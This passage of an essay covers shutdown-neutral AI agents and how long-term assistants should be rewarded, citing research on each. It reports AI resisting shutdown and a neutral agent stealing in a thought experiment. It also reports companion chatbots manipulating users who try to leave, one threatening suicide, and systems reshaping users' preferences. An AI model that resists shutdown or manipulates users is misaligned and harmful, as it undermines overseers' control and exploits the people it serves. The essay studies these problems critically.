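In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. He wants to prevent AI agents from resisting shutdown, so length means the number of steps before the agent is shut down. The agent can prefer one ten-step history to another, but has no preference between any ten-step history and any eleven-step one, however good or bad they are. Given a direct choice between two such histories of different lengths, it picks at random.

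An agent can rarely be certain how long it will run, so its choices usually affect only the probability of each length. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything it values to make one length more likely than another. It compares options by what it would achieve at each possible length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on small grids. The agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The reward for coins shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same run length. After four long runs in a row, for example, the normal reward is multiplied by 0.81 for a fifth long run and by 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random.

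On 200 grids they hadn't seen, two kinds of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 is an even split between lengths. They collected about three-quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose, 11% and 18% better than conventionally trained agents. A language model given similar choices in writing scored 0.96 for neutrality and made the best choice for each length.

Thornley notes that similar conditions might be useful wherever we want an agent to have preferences within a context but not between contexts, so we could apply the idea to the length of a person's history. The calendar program would then have no reason to give up anything to stop at 5 instead of continuing with a week at 2.

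Unfortunately, it would have no reason to give up anything to keep running either. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. If it works, it earns $1 and has a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100. If it steals, it earns $2 but has only a 1% chance of earning the $100. Stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent runs long enough to earn the $100, so it steals, although the expected total is $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but says that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. That reply doesn't apply to a person's life. A program that was neutral about how long a person lived might prefer a slightly more pleasant week for her to a treatment that would probably save her, and nobody could run her life again.

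*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares such agents to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. If pressing the button leads to far more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. Thornley argues that his agent isn't making a mistake in cases like this, because it doesn't prefer the longer history. This is a good defence when the length is the agent's own running time, which we may want it not to care about, but a bad one when it is the length of a person's life.

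Same-length preferences also don't remove the other incentives, because lowering the first week's score, staging a failure and making a trivial promise all leave the length unchanged. Designers can still learn from the proposal that a score for shape is safer when the agent can't choose where the history ends. For a five-day walking holiday, the designer can fix the length and use the score only to arrange the days.

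## Assistants that serve people over months and years

Someone who starts using an AI assistant may keep using it for ten years, with no end date set in advance as there is for a five-day walking holiday. Neither she nor the developer can predict how much of her life it will affect. Developers can train an assistant only over periods for which they have some way to measure success, and that period has often been a single reply.

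### From a single reply to a year of decisions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained language models to give emotional support over conversations of up to 15 or 30 turns. A simulated user starts with needs that the researchers represent as a point in space, and reaching the origin means that the conversation has fully met them. Another model judges how far each reply moves the point. The reward for turn t is the amount by which the distance φ to the origin shrinks:

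r_t = φ_{t−1} − φ_t

Each reward is the drop in distance since the previous turn, so if the distance goes from 10 to 4, then 7, then 2, the rewards are 6, −3 and 5, which add up to 8. A conversation that goes steadily from 10 to 2 also earns 8, because the intermediate distances cancel out in the sum. Zhang and colleagues discount each later turn by 5%, which favours early relief, but they give no extra reward for recovering from a setback.

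On a benchmark of simulated support conversations, this training raised the score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 15.7 to 58.2, and that of Qwen3-32B from 68.9 to 84.2. Training on one total reward for the whole conversation, with the common method GRPO, raised them only to 28.2 and 73.6. Rewarding single turns clearly helped, but the training environment and the benchmark simulate users in the same way, so we don't know whether real people would feel better right after these conversations or a month later.

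*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer span. Its assistant resolves 104 calendar conflicts over a simulated year for each of ten invented users. In each conflict, several events clash and the assistant must accept one. It keeps a short list of what it has inferred about the user's priorities, such as which colleagues come first, and revises the list as it learns which choices were right. The reward gives more weight to consulting or updating the list early in the year, and to ranking the events well later. The trained model chose wrongly 12% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training on examples and 45% with no training. Its error rate also fell by about 75% between the first and last quarters of the year.

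This assistant remembers the past year, but it doesn't value anything about the year as a whole. Each user's priorities stay fixed, and each choice is right or wrong on its own. The assistant uses its memory only to work out what the user wants at each meeting, and an additive theorist could use memory in the same way.

A third approach is to wait for the consequences before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one version of a shopping chatbot on a simulated customer's feedback straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the customer had learned whether the product met her needs. A chatbot can earn a good immediate rating by raising false hopes, but this doesn't improve the later rating if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

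Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
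| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so nobody could have used them to tell which chatbot was worse. Still, Liang and colleagues define the customer's utility as a discounted sum, so they changed when she gives her judgment but not whether it can depend on the shape of what happened.

Anthropic asks for more than any of these rewards measure. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, says that Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" and that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", which is much easier to measure but can conflict with the other aims, as it did for the shoppers who gave their chatbot a good rating just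 after buying the wrong television.

### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

A chatbot rewarded for longer sessions has an incentive to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. A language model played a user who chats briefly and then says she is leaving, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at news she would miss, and some described the character grabbing her arm. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies trained for manipulation on purpose.

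The researchers then had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference, but curiosity did in this group. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

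A company that counted messages would record all this as success. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would give up the app, and needy or coercive messages had the largest effect. A company that wanted to keep its customers for years would therefore have a selfish reason to drop those messages. It would have less reason to drop the teasing "one more thing" messages, which few people resented.

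Longer relationships can go worse. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common such behaviour is.

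*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it analysed, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have invited such messages. But a developer who rewards length might still encourage these messages, because training would reward them whether or not they caused the extra length.

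Developers can test for some of this within one conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a model to look for cliffhangers, guilt and unresolved threads that give the user a reason to come back. It also flags invitations to return, but only those with no concrete task behind them. That exception is sensible, because an assistant that helps Ana keep her promise to Carmen has to bring up unfinished business.

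Few companies seem to plan for the end of a user's relationship with an assistant. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyses online communities of companion users, found that people coped better when they had chosen the ending and it was clearly final. People who blamed the platform and thought the change might be reversible tended to get stuck trying to fix it. Someone who cares how a history ends has good reason to want an assistant that lets her choose a clear, final ending.

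### Three jobs for an assistant

An assistant with a long memory could keep track of a person's commitments, obey rules that depend on what happened earlier, or try to give her life a better shape. These jobs require very different assumptions about what is good for her.

Keeping track of commitments requires the fewest assumptions about well-being. The assistant needs to know what Ana promised, to whom, and who can release her, and it should get these facts right on any view of well-being. If it reminds her on Saturday morning and she turns up, she has kept her word. If it hires a removal firm instead, Carmen's boxes get moved, but Ana hasn't done what she said she would. So even here the assistant should know which part of the task the person has to do herself.

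Rules that depend on the past are harder, because someone has to decide when they stop applying. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A reward machine could easily store her rule, but someone would still have to decide whether her new request cancels it. Carmen could release Ana from her promise, but Alice made her rule for herself, so nobody else has the standing to release her. If telling the assistant to ignore the rule is enough to cancel it, the rule never restrains her, but without some way to cancel it, she has lost control over what she eats.

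The assistant could avoid this by asking Alice how she wants to be able to cancel the rule at the time she sets it. She might say that a request to cancel counts only if she repeats it the next morning. The assistant can then follow her instructions on both days without deciding on which day she was right about food.

Improving the shape of someone's life requires a view about what makes the whole life good. Suppose Omar wants to write a history of his family, which will take 40 weeks. Each week scores 4 if he does the writing and 5 if the assistant does it, because writing is hard and he has other things to enjoy. The assistant can raise every weekly score by doing the writing, which brings the total from 160 to 200. But if having written the book himself would add 60 to the value of his life, it is better for him to write it, for a total of 220.

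Kauppinen's Narrative Calculus implies a similar conclusion, because Omar deserves less credit for a book he didn't write. An additive theorist like Dorsey can agree by spreading the 60 over the weeks of writing, so that each of those weeks scores 5.5. On this view, the mistake was to score the weeks by how pleasant they were. If the scores already include Omar's pride in the finished book, a hedonist will disagree and say that the assistant should write it.

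What an assistant should do for Omar depends on which activities belong to the project he cares about, and it can ask him. He may have no interest in formatting footnotes, and Anthropic points out that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. So it doesn't follow that assistants should generally do less. The assistant also shouldn't make the work harder than necessary so that Omar can take more credit, for the same reason that it shouldn't stage failures for him to overcome.

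Rewarding the assistant for an upward trend would be a worse mistake if the relational view is right than if improvement is valuable for its own sake. Suppose Omar's mood improves for six months. The trend looks the same whether he has got through the most difficult chapters or stopped caring about the book. The reward in MICA has this limitation on a smaller scale. Unless the judge notices the difference, the assistant gets the same reward for soothing a woman who has quarrelled with her sister as for helping her work out what to say to her sister.

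### When the assistant changes what the person wants

So far Omar has known what he wants, but an assistant that talks to him every day may change his wishes. In another version of Alice's story, Carroll and colleagues imagine that her assistant learns to maximise her future satisfaction. It calms her worries about her health, because this works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the prospect would have horrified her at the start.

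Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant might have when a person's preferences can change. Each objective differs in whose judgment counts.

| Preferences the assistant tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each step | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | The assistant can bring her round to anything |
| Those she had at the start | She may never get to change her mind |
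| Those she would have had without the assistant | It can't aim to help her improve on them |
| Those she has at each step, if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | It ignores harm that comes later |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must find the assistant at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

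Their example of Bob shows why it is risky to satisfy whatever preferences people have at each moment. A recommender system can show Bob a conspiracy theory, which he hates and gives a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one 100. After three recommendations the total is 100, so maximizing total reward favors converting him.

Judging everything by someone's original preferences can be just as bad. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. In Velleman's terms, it would sacrifice Derek's interests at every moment to a plan he no longer has.

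Training over a longer period doesn't solve the problem, because it gives an assistant more time to influence someone and benefit from it, as with Bob. Looking only one step ahead isn't safe either, because it can favor clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. Hindsight helps when people have false expectations, but not when their standards have changed. Liang and colleagues' shoppers wanted 8K resolution both before and after the purchase, but a chatbot that persuaded them resolution didn't matter could have earned good ratings at both points.

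Carroll and colleagues also notice that changing the story while keeping the numbers can make the influence seem acceptable. Suppose the system recommends opera instead of conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first opera and loves all the later ones, so the rewards could be the same, but few people would call this manipulation. The two versions of Bob are like the two café owners, whose scores match although their lives differ in value. To judge the influence, we need to know how Bob came to change, such as whether he heard reasons he could check and whether the system hid anything from him.

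Whether a change of values is legitimate therefore seems to depend on the past, as a promise does. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people have preferences about changes in their own preferences, which would at least allow Bob to object to some ways his values might change and welcome others. But those preferences can change too, and the assistant may also influence how they change.

### What a long memory costs

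The three jobs differ in how much the assistant has to know. Tracking Ana's promise takes one entry, which the assistant can delete once she has helped Carmen. It has to keep Alice's rule only as long as she wants. But an assistant that looks for ways to redeem past failures would have to keep records of divorces, illnesses and lost jobs indefinitely, because it can't know which ones a later success might redeem.

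A record of what someone regards as her worst failures is dangerous to store. Li and colleagues warn that even calendar data can reveal confidential relationships, and that someone could misuse a scheduling agent to surveil people or impose a schedule on them. An employer or a violent partner could learn far more from a record of her failures.

The assistant's record of a user may also be unreliable. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of an AI companion, found that the companion's memory system discarded most of what it had noted about its users, and the largest share for those who talked to it most. A person who has confided in an assistant for years may assume that it knows her story, when it has kept only a few fragments and will interpret her life from them.

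Memory also affects how free people are to leave an assistant. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, warns that remembering personal details and shared history can deepen attachment. It recommends letting users delete memories, start again, or leave without guilt. Deletion carries a risk, since Ana would still owe Carmen her help after erasing the assistant's record of the promise, but she can judge that risk for herself. An assistant rewarded for an upward trend would benefit if she erased a few happy months near the beginning, because the trend would then look better.

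### Who decides on the arc

The best reason to leave the arc of a life to the person living it is that nobody else knows which arc is best. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rising life is better than a falling one, and Berg's Crystal, who wants to try everything once, may be living as well as someone with a single great project. If an assistant tried to shape the lives of its millions of users, it would apply one contested theory to all of them. Its developer would also have a conflict of interest. As Chen and Hiniker point out, the companies behind AI companions profit when users invest in the relationship, so a company could easily persuade itself that using its product heavily is part of a good life.

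Users should decide the course of their own lives, but that does not justify rewarding an assistant for whatever pleases them in each session. The companion apps were not designed to direct anyone's life, but they change a user's life if they keep her talking past midnight every night. Her freedom to leave is not enough protection if the app has learned how to keep her from leaving.

Developers can check for harm over months without training the assistant to optimise outcomes over those months. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audited three chatbots and found that one, GPT-4.1, asked users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. Tests that score replies to a fixed set of prompts would have missed this. A developer that kept choosing the version with the best monthly results would slowly be optimising for those results, and the problems with influence would return. But a developer needs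 much less of a theory of the good life to check whether people who wanted to leave could do so than to choose a direction for them.

Anthropic similarly says it wants to avoid "imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals". It appeals instead to the common knowledge that flattery, manipulation and isolation do harm, that moralising is disrespectful, and that honesty and support for someone's growth show care. Most of these are standards for how the assistant behaves towards a person, so a reviewer can apply them without deciding how that person's life should go. They still involve judgments that some users will reject. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's account of how it sets out its models' intended behaviour, says people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question it, which is a good reason to publish such judgments.

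Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between adding value cautiously, which may mean doing very little, and making difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Caution seems right when an assistant could influence the course of a whole life, because a mistake could last for decades. For a smaller project, the user can decide for herself which kinds of influence are acceptable. Someone who wants to run a marathon in October can ask her assistant to plan the training, encourage her when she wants to skip a run, and drop the subject after the race. If she decides in August that she would rather swim, it can ask once whether she is sure and then help her find a pool.
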